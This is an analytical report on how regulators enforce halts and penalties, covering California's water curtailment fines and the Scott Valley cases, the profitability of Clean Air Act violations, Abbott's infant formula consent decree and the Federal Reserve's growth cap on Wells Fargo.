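The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 460* (2024) raised the maximum fine for diverting water contrary to a curtailment order from $500 a day to $10,000 a day, plus $2,500 for each acre-foot. Both apply from the first day of the violation. The board no longer needs a final cease-and-desist order before it can seek a large fine, which removes the period of low fines that the Shasta ranchers used. For other breaches of the board's regulations and orders, the maximum rose from $500 to $1,000 a day. The board must also adjust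 the fines for inflation every year. The $2,500 charge per acre-foot rose to $3,000 in 2026 because the law rounds fines of that size to the nearest thousand dollars.

If the original version of the law had applied in August 2022, the association could have faced fines of $80,000 for the eight days and about $1.19 million for 476 acre-feet. The total, about $1.27 million, is close to $16,000 per member and consistent with CalMatters' (2024) estimate of more than $1.2 million. Because most of the penalty depends on volume, a large diverter would owe much more than a small one, unlike under the old daily fine.

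An early version of the bill, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Water, Parks, and Wildlife's *AB 460 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023), would have let the board issue interim relief orders. Agri-Pulse's *A four-year push for water reforms ends with a stripped-down bill* described this as the power to order an immediate halt to diversions. The legislature left out this power, which would have helped most during the breach itself. The board can make a breach far more expensive afterwards, but it still has no quick way to turn off the pumps.

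### The first cases after the new law

The board's first large case in the area after the law took effect relied on the older $10,000 rule. In the State Water Resources Control Board's *Administrative Civil Liability Complaint* (2025), staff accused a Scott Valley farmer of ignoring a final cease-and-desist order to install water meters and stop diverting until they were in place. Staff proposed a penalty of $90,000, out of a maximum of $1.08 million. Fines deter only if the authority can collect them, and the farmer had not paid two earlier penalties, one from 2020, despite a lien on the property. The board's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) scheduled a hearing for April 2026.

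The new curtailment fines got their first real use in 2026. On 21 July, State Water Resources Control Board staff filed a complaint against the Scott Valley Irrigation District, the largest diverter in that watershed. The board's *Water Rights Enforcement* page lists four violation notices to the district since October 2023, the fourth in May 2026.

According to the State Water Resources Control Board's *Administrative Civil Liability Complaint* (2026), the district kept diverting for six days after the halt of 21 May. Its president later said that livestock owners had needed time to find other water, much as the Shasta ranchers had argued. When rain raised the river, the board let the district resume on condition that it stop if the flow fell to 175 cubic feet per second. The flow fell below that on 31 May, but the district kept diverting. Its president disputed the board's power to halt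 diversions while the river was above the minimum of 125, and said the district would stop when the flow reached that level. It stopped on 3 June. In effect, the district had replaced the board's threshold with one that suited it better, depriving users with older rights of water they were entitled to.

Staff could follow all this through the district's own meter, which posts its readings online. They counted ten days of violation and 317 acre-feet of water, for a maximum fine of $1,051,000, but proposed $300,000. They considered the immediate environmental harm minor, since the river was below its minimum on only two of the ten days. They also credited the district for its work on refilling groundwater in winter and considered that this was the first year of complaints under the new fines.

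The proposed fine is about $946 per acre-foot, more than 100 times the Shasta figure. That is a much stronger deterrent, but staff could not calculate the district's gain, so they could not show that the fine exceeded it. The district requested a hearing on 3 August, and ten days later the State Water Resources Control Board sent the case to mediation in its *Notice of Assignment for Alternative Dispute Resolution* (2026). The latest notices on the board's *Administrative Hearings Office* page run to early November and include no decision on the fine.

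## Clean Air Act settlements and whether violating still pays

California's water officials could not work out how much the Scott Valley Irrigation District had gained by pumping when they proposed its fine, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a computer program that estimates such gains for polluters. Nathan Atkinson, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, repeated the program's calculation for hundreds of Clean Air Act cases. In 36 percent of them, the company profited from the violation even after paying its penalty, and nearly every large violation was profitable. These results are good evidence on whether penalties match what companies gain by breaking the law, but much weaker evidence on whether companies obey the consent decrees that end most of these cases.

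### How to price a delay

A company that fits a pollution filter ten years late still has to buy the filter. What it gains is the use of the money in the meantime. Under a 1991 EPA policy, a penalty should at least remove this gain, with a further amount for the seriousness of the offence. Suppose a company spends $1 million in 2010 on equipment it should have had in 2000. The program estimates the gain in four steps:

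1. Construction was cheaper in 2000, so the equipment would have cost about $708,000 then.
2. To have $1 million ready in 2010, the company needed to invest only about $426,000 in 2000. The program assumes that the money earns the average return that companies pay their lenders and shareholders.
3. The difference, about $282,000, is the gain in 2000.
4. After ten years of the same return, that gain is worth about $662,000.

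The steps reduce to

gain = C × (k × (1 + r)^n − 1)

where C is what the equipment eventually costs, k is the earlier construction price as a share of the later one, r is the yearly return and n is the number of years. Any penalty below $662,000 would leave this company richer than if it had obeyed on time.

Atkinson (2023), in *Profiting from Pollution*, applied the method to civil court cases against stationary polluters such as power plants, refineries and cement works. The cases came from the EPA's enforcement database, with complaints filed up to 2019. Atkinson excluded the smaller cases that the agency handles without a court because the data do not show how long those violations lasted. In the median case, the company had to spend $1.57 million to comply and $400,000 on penalties. A few very large cases raised the averages to $37.5 million for compliance and $1.1 million for penalties.

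Even for the court cases, the database does not record when a violation began or ended. Atkinson therefore measured the time from the EPA's referral of a case to the Justice Department until the government filed its complaint, which it usually does when the case settles. That period averaged 2.7 years. Real violations start earlier and often end later, so the estimated gains are probably too low. The four steps also treat the whole cost as postponed, although a plant without a filter entirely avoids the cost of running one during those years.

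### Large violations paid best

Across all the cases, companies gained an estimated $4.15 billion from delay and paid $961 million in penalties. The penalties would have had to be 4.3 times as large to remove the gain. But most companies did not profit. The median gain was $130,000, and penalties typically exceeded gains below about $706,000. Above that level, the shortfall grew with the size of the gain. Among the quarter of cases with the highest compliance costs (above $10 million), the median gain was 6.3 times the penalty, and among the top 5 percent it was 16.7 times.

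The companies as a group still profited from violating unless the EPA overestimated compliance costs about fivefold. Atkinson's penalty totals also err on the high side, because they include the full cost of environmental projects that companies undertake in exchange for a lower fine. In 2001 the EPA's inspector general reported that some violators had earned or saved money through such projects, with benefits ranging from $572,640 to more than $32 million.

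### The ASARCO smelter

The copper producer ASARCO runs a smelter in Hayden, Arizona. Federal limits on hazardous emissions from large copper smelters took effect for existing plants in June 2005, but ASARCO claimed its smelter emitted too little to be covered. In 2011, EPA investigators concluded it had been breaking the limits all along. In November 2015, the company agreed to a consent decree that required it to make improvements the EPA expected to cost $150 million, pay a $4.5 million penalty, and spend $9 million on local projects such as paving a road and dealing with lead paint.

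Atkinson counted the delay from September 2011 to the date of the decree. The improvements would have cost $142.7 million in 2011, but ASARCO needed to set aside only $118.3 million then to pay for them in 2015. Atkinson calculated that the $24.4 million difference grew to $32.6 million by 2015, though the intermediate figures imply closer to $31 million. After subtracting the penalty and the projects, Atkinson put ASARCO's profit from the violation at $19.1 million.

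The true profit was probably much larger. The violation had begun six years before Atkinson's starting date, and ASARCO did not finish the work until August 2019, at a total cost of $229 million. Using those figures, Atkinson estimated that the gain could have been as high as $185 million. This estimate is on the high side because it assumes that ASARCO paid for everything in 2019, when it spread the spending over several years. The law would have allowed a penalty of about $139 million by the date of the decree, some 30 times what the government obtained.

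ASARCO's violation was still profitable even though the government had already caught the company and a sanction was effectively certain. As with the Shasta ranchers, better detection alone would not have changed the result. Atkinson cites research that found no meaningful reputational penalty for environmental violations, so probably little besides the sanction offset the company's gain.

A company deciding whether to comply has even less to fear, because it may never get caught. Atkinson gives the example of DuPont, which eventually lost money over its toxic emissions. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales calculated that DuPont could still have expected to profit from polluting if the chance of detection was below 19 percent.

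### Why the EPA settles for less

The EPA could have sought a larger penalty in every case where the violation was profitable. At 2023 rates, the legal maximum was roughly $37 million per violation per year. Yet Illinois Power and its successor paid the largest penalty of any stationary polluter in Atkinson's data, and it was $24 million, including projects.

Atkinson thinks the most likely explanation is that officials have limited resources and want the pollution to stop. A company that faces a very large penalty is more likely to fight it in court, and may keep polluting while it does. On average, settling a profitable violation cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about 15,400 tons a year and nitrogen oxides by about 4,400 tons. Atkinson values those cuts at between $67 million and $346 million a year. Delaying them by a year to win another $20 million from the company would make little sense.

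The settlements may therefore be sensible individually and still encourage violations. As in the flood-plain problem, one party cannot keep its word, and here it is the regulator. The EPA would like companies to believe that it will take away everything they gain from violating, but once a plant is polluting, the EPA has good reason to accept less. Companies that expect this have less reason to comply on time.

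The penalty formula also favours large violators because it adds fixed amounts for the length of a violation, such as $5,000 for one month or $25,000 for two years. Those sums can exceed what a small plant gained, but they make no difference to a smelter that has put off a $150 million upgrade.

### What happens after a decree

None of this shows that companies disobey consent decrees, because Atkinson measured profits only up to the settlement. The study also covered only companies that the government took to court, so the 36 percent is not the share of all polluters that profit from violations. ASARCO complied fully with its decree in August 2019, ahead of the deadline at the end of that year, although the work cost about 50 percent more than expected.

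Clean Air Act settlements usually require new equipment, which lets a plant keep operating. Companies typically gained about 15 percent of the cost of compliance by delaying it. A company that has to stop production also loses its revenue, so it could have a much stronger reason to disobey.

Direct evidence on whether companies obey the decrees is patchy, partly because the EPA has not always checked. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Can Reduce Risk of Undetected Clean Air Act Violations* (2015) examined three decrees from 2006 to 2011 and two plants under each. The agency's files lacked reports that the decrees required, and none of the seven regional offices the auditors interviewed had a proper system for tracking compliance in those plants' industries. Senior enforcement officials said they had chosen to focus on violators not yet under a decree.

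The worst gaps involved Rhodia, a maker of sulphuric acid. The company told regulators about three possible breaches of the acid mist limit at its Baton Rouge plant in 2010 and 2011. The auditors thought two might have been real violations, with emissions between 50 and 768 times the limit. They also found other possible breaches at the company's plants, such as missed equipment checks and incomplete reports. Under the decree, all of these together could have cost Rhodia $226,100 in stipulated penalties. The auditors found no sign that the EPA had reviewed the incidents, demanded the money or decided to waive it. For a time, the regional office had not assigned anyone to monitor the decree.

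We can't infer a national rate of noncompliance from six plants, because the auditors did not visit them and chose decrees that covered many facilities or promised large cuts in pollution. The EPA could still collect stipulated penalties from Rhodia until the decree ended, but such penalties deter violations only if someone notices the breach and demands payment. The EPA's *Audit of Compliance with Enforcement Instruments* (2001) had already found cases in which the agency had no evidence that violators had corrected significant violations.

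### Sewer deadlines that keep moving

Compliance is better documented for city sewers. Many older American cities carry sewage and rainwater in the same pipes, which overflow into rivers during heavy rain. By 2015, 47 communities had signed federal consent decrees to reduce these overflows, at an estimated cost of more than $32 billion. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs to Track Whether Its Major Municipal Settlements* (2015) reported that in October 2014, 76 percent of the decrees signed after 2007 were in general compliance with all their critical milestones. Three of the seven EPA regions with such decrees reported missed milestones, and four said they had needed to renegotiate some decrees, partly because of money or time.

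The decrees changed what cities did. Atlanta reported that its overflows fell from 80 a year to fewer than four after work began under a 1998 decree. But the 76 percent figure may overstate how well cities kept their original promises, since a city that renegotiates a deadline can meet the new one.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at how far such dates can move. GAO's *Combined Sewer Overflows* (2023) covered 11 cities, eight of which were still working on their plans in October 2022. All eight had revised their original completion dates:

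| City | Original date | Revised date | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | 2012 | 2037 | 25 |
| Harrisburg | 2014 | 2038 | 24 |
| Cumberland | 2000 | 2023 | 23 |
| Springfield | 2009 | 2031 | 22 |
| Morgantown | 2020 | 2035 | 15 |
| Nashville | 2023 | 2031 | 8 |
| Kansas City | 2035 | 2040 | 5 |
| Cincinnati | 2022 | Under negotiation | Unknown |

Some of these cities were working under permits or state orders, not federal decrees, and regulators had not fully approved all the new dates. A later date does not always mean a city was stalling. In Harrisburg, for example, regulators decided the original plan was inadequate, and the city never carried it out. Other cities kept to their schedules. Oswego, New York, finished in 2021, the year its federal decree required.

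EPA officials told GAO that they usually deal with missed milestones through the penalties agreed in the decree. But a regulator has few ways to make a city finish faster, because it can't shut down the sewers, and the residents who would pay a fine also pay for the construction. Extensions are often the only practical answer, as they were for Alcoa's late power plant. By contrast, when a private company has to stop one profitable activity, regulators can usually enforce the halt without cutting off an essential service.

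### Evidence that fines work

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills using water pollution records from 1988 to 1996, and compared each mill's chance of exceeding its limits with the fines, inspections and other official actions in its state over the previous two years. The records contained 423 violations and only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

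One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all the effect came from a change in the regulator's reputation, and mills that saw a neighbour fined improved almost as much as the fined mill. The reputational effect faded to about 27 percent in the second year. Slightly more than 2 percent of mills were in violation in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction would bring that below 1 percent.

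Official actions without a fine, such as formal notices and administrative consent orders (settlements reached with an agency outside court), had no detectable effect. There were only 44 such actions, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Even so, the result suggests that a company may ignore a formal order that carries no fine.

The study's weaknesses are that it relies on a small number of fines from the 1990s and that the mills measured their own pollution. Shimshack and Ward looked for signs that mills reported differently when an inspector was present and found none. A simple comparison also gave a similar result, with violation rates 62 percent lower in the year after a fine than in other years.

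These findings are compatible with Atkinson's. A paper mill can often avoid a violation through better maintenance or closer attention, and a $48,000 fine may be enough to make that worthwhile. A fine that size would do little to persuade a company to spend $150 million on a smelter, which is the closer comparison to a costly halt. Fines seem to work well when compliance is cheap, and in Atkinson's large violations it was expensive.

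### Certainty and size

A regulator that wants to deter violations can catch more offenders or fine them more heavily. In the simple test from the first section, the two are interchangeable. But larger fines should do more to deter risk-averse companies, while a higher chance of getting caught should do more to deter risk-seeking ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether raising the size of a penalty deters violations more than raising its likelihood. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen 2012) found in laboratory experiments that larger penalties deterred people more than an equivalent rise in the chance of punishment. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen 2012) asked environmental managers at chemical plants how they would respond to hypothetical fines, and found that they responded equally to increases in size and likelihood. The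 managers also became more willing to comply after an imagined fine, even when the chance and size of the next one were unchanged. None of their plants had paid a penalty in the previous two years, so imagining a fine may have made the risk feel more real.

*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2023) found a different result in actual records of wastewater from chemical plants. When certainty and severity were both already high, raising either one reduced pollution, with certainty the more effective, but when both were low, raising either one was counterproductive. The simple test cannot explain the second finding, since a higher expected fine should never make pollution more attractive. The finding suggests that a small improvement to a weak enforcement system may not reduce pollution.

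Enforcement of American environmental law has become less certain. ENR's *EPA Watchdog Audits Cite Enforcement Falloff in Recent Years*, a trade press account of two inspector general reports, states that from 2007 to 2018 the number of EPA enforcement actions with penalties fell by 48 percent and the number that required companies to correct violations fell by 58 percent. More recently, PEER (2026), an advocacy group for public employees in environmental agencies, counted 2,374 major sources of air pollution that had gone at least five years without a full compliance evaluation. An overdue evaluation makes a violation easier to miss, though it does not mean that a plant is breaking the law.

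## Abbott's infant formula plant under a consent decree

Abbott's factory in Sturgis, Michigan, made about 20 percent of America's infant formula, so regulators could not close it without disrupting an essential supply. It shut in February 2022 after inspectors found dangerous bacteria inside. Store shelves emptied, and the government soon needed the plant open almost as much as Abbott did. Abbott reopened it that June under a consent decree that requires the company to stop production if its own tests find the bacteria in its products. The public record does not show whether this has ever happened.

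### How the plant came to close

*Cronobacter sakazakii* is a common bacterium that can kill young babies. Abbott's own tests found *Cronobacter* in finished formula in August 2019 and again in June 2020, according to the Justice Department's complaint of May 2022. The company caught both batches before they reached consumers. In September 2019, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited the plant for not testing a representative sample of a finished formula before distribution, according to the FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* (2022).

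More warnings came in 2021. In February, a former employee filed a federal whistleblower complaint about failing equipment and formula sold without enough proof of its safety, as Taylor (2022) reported in Fortune. In September, FDA inspectors found unsanitary conditions and workers who had not sanitised their hands. The agency neither issued a formal warning nor made Abbott stop (Medical Xpress, 2022).

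The FDA returned to the plant on 31 January 2022 because four infants who had consumed its formula had fallen ill. Two of them died. The FDA's inspection record (2022) lists 20 occasions that February on which Abbott found Cronobacter in its production areas. On 17 February the agency warned consumers not to use certain products, and Abbott recalled them and halted production. Investigators never definitively linked the plant to the illnesses. They had bacterial samples from only two infants, and neither matched the strains in the plant, according to Abbott's *An Update on Our Sturgis Facility and a Misleading ProPublica Story* (2025).

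### Pressure to reopen

In the week to 8 May, more than 40 percent of formula was out of stock nationwide, according to a retail data firm that NBC Bay Area cited. The FDA preferred another firm's figures, which showed nearly 80 percent in stock. Pandemic disruption had already strained supplies, but the closure made the shortage much worse, which put babies at risk too. The investigative newsroom ProPublica described a survey of mostly low-income families in which nearly half of parents had resorted to at least one unsafe feeding practice, such as watering down formula.

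Abbott says it had warned the FDA before the shutdown that a long closure would cause a shortage. By May the government was trying to increase the supply of formula. The FDA let Abbott release specialty formula it was holding for further tests, case by case, to people who urgently needed it, according to Food Safety Magazine (2022). The Biden administration eased import rules, airlifted formula from Europe and used emergency powers to prioritise domestic production, according to ABC News' *Abbott agrees to settlement over closure of largest baby formula plant* (2026).

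The government filed the proposed decree on 16 May. In the White House's *Justice Department Files Complaint and Proposed Consent Decree*, the Attorney General said the action would help "safely increase the supply of baby formula". In a company statement, Abbott's chief executive, Robert Ford, also presented it as a step towards easing the shortage (Abbott, 2022). Yet according to Food Safety News' *Abbott resumes production of infant formula under strict eye of FDA* (2022), the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, told Congress that inspectors had found "disgusting" conditions, and had no confidence that the plant could reopen without federal intervention.

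Abbott restarted production on 4 June, 19 days after the filing. Food Poisoning Bulletin reported that Representative Rosa DeLauro asked how the company had fixed everything in 10 days when the FDA had recently testified that a safe reopening was "several weeks" away. Later that month a flood closed the plant again, and Food Safety News' *Infant formula plant remains closed for flood cleanup* (2022) reported that there was no word on how long the cleanup would take. The flood prolonged the shortage but did not test the decree. Even after a restart, new cans would take at least six to eight weeks to reach stores.

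### Two routes back to production

Part of the answer to DeLauro is in the decree's terms. The Justice Department's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2022) set easier conditions for specialty formulas, which babies with unusual medical needs depend on, than for ordinary ones. To restart specialty production, Abbott had to hire an outside expert, clean and dry the equipment, test the surroundings for pathogens and send the FDA the expert's report. It did not have to wait for the FDA's approval or correct every deficiency inspectors had listed in March.

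Abbott had to wait longer to make ordinary formula. The expert had to inspect the whole plant and certify that Abbott had corrected all the March deficiencies. The FDA also had to agree in writing to Abbott's plans for sanitation, staff training, and testing of the factory and its products. The agency had 20 working days to review the plans and could take 20 more. Abbott could not treat the FDA's silence as consent.

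The decree also required Abbott to prioritise production in a way that would minimise market disruption. For up to 15 working days after specialty production began, Abbott could keep distributing powder that it had made before the shutdown and not recalled. These concessions were reasonable in a shortage and don't prove that the FDA accepted an unsafe plant, but they suggest that the agency had less freedom than it would have had with a small producer. If Abbott broke the decree, the FDA would risk another shortage by closing the plant again, and Abbott knew this. Airlifts and imports made a closure easier to sustain, so a regulator that may have to halt an essential supplier has good reason to arrange substitutes in advance.

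### What makes production stop

The decree's stop clause applies if any test finds Cronobacter or Salmonella in a finished product or one still in production. Abbott must then:

1. stop production as soon as practicable, and at the latest when it finishes any batch in progress;
2. send the result to the FDA within 24 hours, with written confirmation that it has stopped;
3. destroy the affected batch, find the source of the contamination and fix it;
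4. wait for the FDA's written permission to restart.

The FDA has 15 working days to answer a request to restart and can take 15 more. If it refuses, it must explain why, and Abbott can ask again.

If this clause had applied in 2019 and 2020, Abbott would have had to stop production twice in ten months, once for each contaminated batch. The findings of February 2022 would not have triggered it, because they came from the factory environment. When Abbott finds Cronobacter on a floor or a machine, it can keep running, but it must clean, investigate and take more samples, and tell the FDA within 24 hours if the species is *sakazakii*. This distinction makes sense because Cronobacter is so common that a plant might rarely operate if it stopped after every positive swab. But if the 2022 findings recurred, the FDA would have to judge whether production should stop.

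To act on that judgement, the FDA can inspect without notice, at Abbott's expense, and can order a stop for any breach of the decree or food safety law. Abbott may object before stopping unless the FDA declares a significant public health concern, in which case Abbott must stop at once and argue in court afterwards. Requiring an immediate stop removes the kind of delay that let the Shasta ranchers pump before a tougher order became final. A judge can overturn the FDA's decision only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

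Abbott must pay $30,000 for each day it violates the decree, up to $5 million a year, on top of any other remedy. It would reach the cap after 167 days and owe nothing more under this clause for further violations that year. These sums are small for a company of Abbott's size, so deterrence has to come mostly from the threat of closure or a contempt ruling.

Abbott also chooses and pays its own expert, who may do other consulting for the company and serve as its auditor. These arrangements weaken the expert's independence. However, the auditor must send each report to Abbott and the FDA at the same time, so Abbott cannot soften it before the agency reads it.

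### Inspections and workers' accounts

In an inspection that ended in December 2022, seven months after Abbott signed the decree, the FDA found six cases in which staff had not taken the required swabs after cleaning up a leak, ProPublica reported. Inspectors also saw "apparent insects and dust like debris" near equipment. Six missed swabbings are few for a plant that often takes more than 10,000 swabs a month, but bacteria are most likely to grow in wet areas. A later inspection record from the FDA (2024) also lists a past "deviation from the procedural requirements of a decree of injunction" and Abbott's corrections. The entry does not identify the requirement, so it doesn't show whether Abbott ignored a positive test.

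In ProPublica's April 2025 investigation, current and former workers said that staff sometimes skipped swabs during maintenance and left leaks unrepaired, and that supervisors had resisted shutting down machinery to deal with them. They also said managers had retaliated against people who complained. One worker said that in February 2025 a senior manager told staff to improve profit margins by making more formula or throwing less away. Workers also described an employee using cardboard from a trash bin to funnel coconut oil into a tank.

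Abbott called the allegations untrue or misleading and denied retaliating. It acknowledged that someone had used cardboard, in breach of its procedures, but denied that the cardboard came from the trash and said tests of 900 cans from that batch were all negative. It had added more than 300 staff and spent $60 million on the plant since 2022. It also noted that Sturgis made 41 percent less formula in 2024 than in 2021. That drop makes a general rush for volume less likely, although managers can still press staff to run the remaining lines faster.

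The best evidence for Abbott is a 19-day FDA inspection that ended on 4 April 2025 and covered the workers' complaints. According to Abbott, inspectors made no written observations. By then, Abbott counted 12 FDA inspections since May 2022 and ProPublica counted 10, most of which had required no action. Mansour Samadpour, whose firm IEH audits the plant, told ProPublica at Abbott's request that the plant had no systemic problem with missed swabs. Earlier IEH audits had found staff not following procedures, but the latest, which neither company released, had not. A clean inspection is better evidence of the plant's general condition than anonymous complaints are, but it is weaker evidence about a leak that staff mopped up months before.

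### Prosecutors and the $385 million settlement

The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into the plant in 2023. In *Baby formula maker Abbott Labs to pay nearly $385 million*, Lynch (2026) reported for CBS News that prosecutors wanted to bring felony charges and that the head of the department's Criminal Division supported them, but that senior officials made them close the case.

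The department continued with a civil case, arguing that Abbott had caused government programmes to buy formula that broke safety rules. In a February 2026 filing, its lawyers wrote that Abbott had "repeatedly lied" to federal and state agencies, according to the *Letter to Acting AG Blanche re Abbott Labs* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office. Law360 reported that Abbott had already asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that no tainted formula had left the plant.

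In September 2026 Abbott agreed to pay $384,999,040 without admitting liability. According to the Justice Department's *Abbott Agrees to Pay Over $384M to Settle Allegations* (2026), the settlement covers claims from 2018 to the end of 2022 over products from Sturgis and a plant in Arizona. That period runs more than seven months past the decree, but this does not establish that Abbott violated it. The payment is 77 times the most Abbott could owe in a year under the decree's daily penalties. But it came more than four years after the shutdown, so a manager deciding whether to stop a production line might give such a payment much less weight than its size suggests.

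### When the operator reports its own trigger

No public record shows a stop under the decree's bacteria clause. Abbott's products may simply have tested clean. The decree doesn't require Abbott to publish its test results, so it could also have found contamination, stopped and told only the FDA. Or it could have missed or concealed a positive result. Outsiders have no good way to tell which of these happened. The FDA is better placed, because Abbott says it sends the agency environmental results every week and product results every month, though the FDA still relies on Abbott for those results.

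An operator that reports honestly loses money immediately. If Abbott reports a positive test, it loses a batch, has to find the source and may wait six weeks for the FDA's answer. If it hid the result for six weeks, it would owe $1.26 million in daily penalties, but only if somebody found out. Hiding it would still be reckless, because a sick baby or a contempt case could cost far more.

A subtler danger is that staff look less hard for contamination. When a worker skips a swab after a leak, there is no result to conceal, and nobody learns that the product needs closer examination. The lapses of December 2022 therefore matter more to the stop clause than the cardboard does. The decree partly guards against lax testing by requiring samples from the beginning, middle and end of every lot. Abbott says it tests six times as many finished samples for Cronobacter as federal rules require, which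 a company trying to avoid a trigger would be unlikely to do. Its own tests also caught the contaminated batches of 2019 and 2020.

Employees can also reveal hidden test results. Three whistleblowers will share $69 million of the federal settlement, according to Claims Journal's *Abbott to Pay $385 Million to End US Claims Over Infant Formula* (2026). Such payments give employees a powerful reason to come forward, but they depend on a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. That law works here because public programmes buy so much formula. For an operator without government customers, it would be safer to have an outside laboratory take the samples and send the results directly to the regulator.

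The decree can end only after 60 months of continuous compliance, counted from the restart of ordinary production, so Abbott cannot seek release before mid-2027. A proposed settlement with shareholders would extend some of the monitoring. Bloomberg Tax's *Abbott Labs Leaders, Shareholders Settle Infant Formula Suit* (2026) reported that Abbott would invest $40 million in the plant over five years and maintain its sanitation and environmental testing programmes under the settlement.

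## The Federal Reserve's growth cap on Wells Fargo

In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, the fourth-largest US bank, from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it had repaired its governance and risk controls. The Fed needed only a standard set of accounts to check compliance, whereas Abbott's stop clause depends on bacteria tests that Abbott runs itself. Wells Fargo's executives expected to finish the repairs in 2018. The cap lasted more than seven years and, by one estimate, cost the bank about $39 billion in profit, but the bank stayed under it.

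### The limit and the way out

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Other abuses soon came to light, such as charging people for car insurance they did not need. The Federal Reserve concluded that the bank had pursued growth without properly controlling its risks. According to the Fed's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank would replace four directors within the year, and every current director had to sign the order.

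The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) needed no court's approval because it was a consent order. From 30 June 2018, Wells Fargo's average total assets over the latest two quarters could not exceed the total it had reported for 31 December 2017, unless the Fed agreed in writing. The limit uses a form that large banks' parent companies already file every quarter. Wells Fargo's *1Q18 Quarterly Supplement* (2018) put the ceiling at $1.952 trillion, measured as a daily average. If the bank averaged $1.930 trillion in one quarter, it could average up to $1.974 trillion in the next. A sudden inflow of money would not break the limit by itself, but the bank would have to offset it within months.

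To be free to grow again, Wells Fargo had to:

1. send the Fed, within 60 days, a plan for better oversight by its board and another for managing compliance and operational risks, such as broken rules and faulty procedures;
2. receive written notice that both plans were acceptable;
3. carry out the plans and complete a review by outside experts, to the Fed's satisfaction;
4. receive written notice that it had met all these conditions.

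The bank could propose the outside experts, but the Fed had to accept them and the scope of their work. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco decided whether the bank had met each condition, with the agreement of the Fed's director of supervision. In December 2018, Fed chair Jerome Powell promised Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Fed's governing board would vote before the cap ended.

Wells Fargo waived its rights to a hearing and to challenge the Federal Reserve's order in court. A judge had blocked California's 2015 water notices because the recipients got no hearing, so the waiver ruled out an obvious legal objection.

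### How the bank stayed under the cap

Accepting deposits makes a bank larger, even if it lends none of the money, because the cash counts as an asset. Wells Fargo therefore began by moving out about $15 billion that other financial institutions had deposited, in the first quarter of 2018. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* explains that the bank gave up deposits from large institutions, which usually demand higher interest, to leave room for deposits from households and for the cash that companies use to pay staff and bills.

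The bank ended 2018 with $1.895 trillion in assets, 3 percent less than a year earlier, according to *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo*. *How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo* reported that by the end of 2019 the bank had cut its cash holdings by 34 percent and expanded its reverse repos, which are short-term loans secured by securities. It later sold its student loans, its asset management arm and other businesses. Charlie Scharf, chief executive since October 2019, said these sales helped with the cap but were made for strategic reasons.

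The cap was hardest to keep in spring 2020. As the pandemic spread, companies drew on credit lines the bank had already promised, and customers deposited large sums. Scharf said the bank had kept a cushion but had not anticipated flows on that scale, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo struggling to stay under asset cap amid pandemic, CEO says*. Levitt reported for Bloomberg, in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, that executives held daily "war rooms" to stay under the cap. The bank also sold hundreds of millions of dollars of assets, including some from financing that helps companies such as Walmart pay their suppliers. It narrowly stayed under the cap for two quarters, according to Fox Business' *Wells Fargo sold assets to stay under Fed asset cap*.

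The government then launched the Paycheck Protection Program, under which banks arranged emergency loans for small businesses. Wells Fargo announced that it could make only $10 billion of these loans before it reached the cap. This annoyed some Fed officials, but on 8 April the Fed agreed to exclude the loans from the cap, along with those from a second programme it was planning. The Federal Reserve (2020) called the change temporary and narrow. The Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* required the bank to give its processing fees from the excluded loans to the Treasury or to approved non-profits that support small businesses. The conditions for lifting the cap stayed the same. The relief did little at first, as the bank had arranged only about $120 million of loans when the programme's initial $349 billion ran out days later.

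This exception was well designed because it let the bank help in an emergency but gave it little to gain from seeking a wider exemption or prolonging this one. In the Scott Valley, by contrast, farmers who used the escape clause kept the income from the crops they watered.

### What the cap cost

Wells Fargo at first expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million after tax. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) reported that Bloomberg's estimate of the total had reached about $4 billion by August 2020. The estimate rose to about $36 billion by February 2025 and $39 billion by that June, when InvestmentNews published *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025). The final figure averages more than $5 billion a year, over ten times the bank's forecast for 2018.

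Bloomberg's 2020 estimate assumed that without the cap, Wells Fargo would have grown as fast as its main rivals, though a bank recovering from scandals might have grown more slowly or earned less on its extra assets. The estimate also left out the billions the bank was spending on repairs and any customers it lost for good. But rivals' assets did rise, by 18.5 to 141.8 percent between the end of 2017 and early 2025, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. In InsuranceNewsNet's *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*, Siddharth Vij, who co-wrote a study of the cap, said it had cost the bank deposits equal to 2.2 percent of the US total.

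The fall in the bank's share price is a poorer guide to the cap's cost. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo's market value is down $220 billion since Fed cap* (2020) appeared in May, when the pandemic had hurt bank shares across the country. The cost also varied from year to year. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually* reports that more than five years in, Scharf said the cap was "not a material limitation" at the time, given the state of deposits and loan demand.

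An operator that badly underestimates the cost of a halt has good reason to abandon it later. Wells Fargo badly underestimated the cost of its growth cap, but the Federal Reserve's order gave it no way to withdraw.

### The rush to get out

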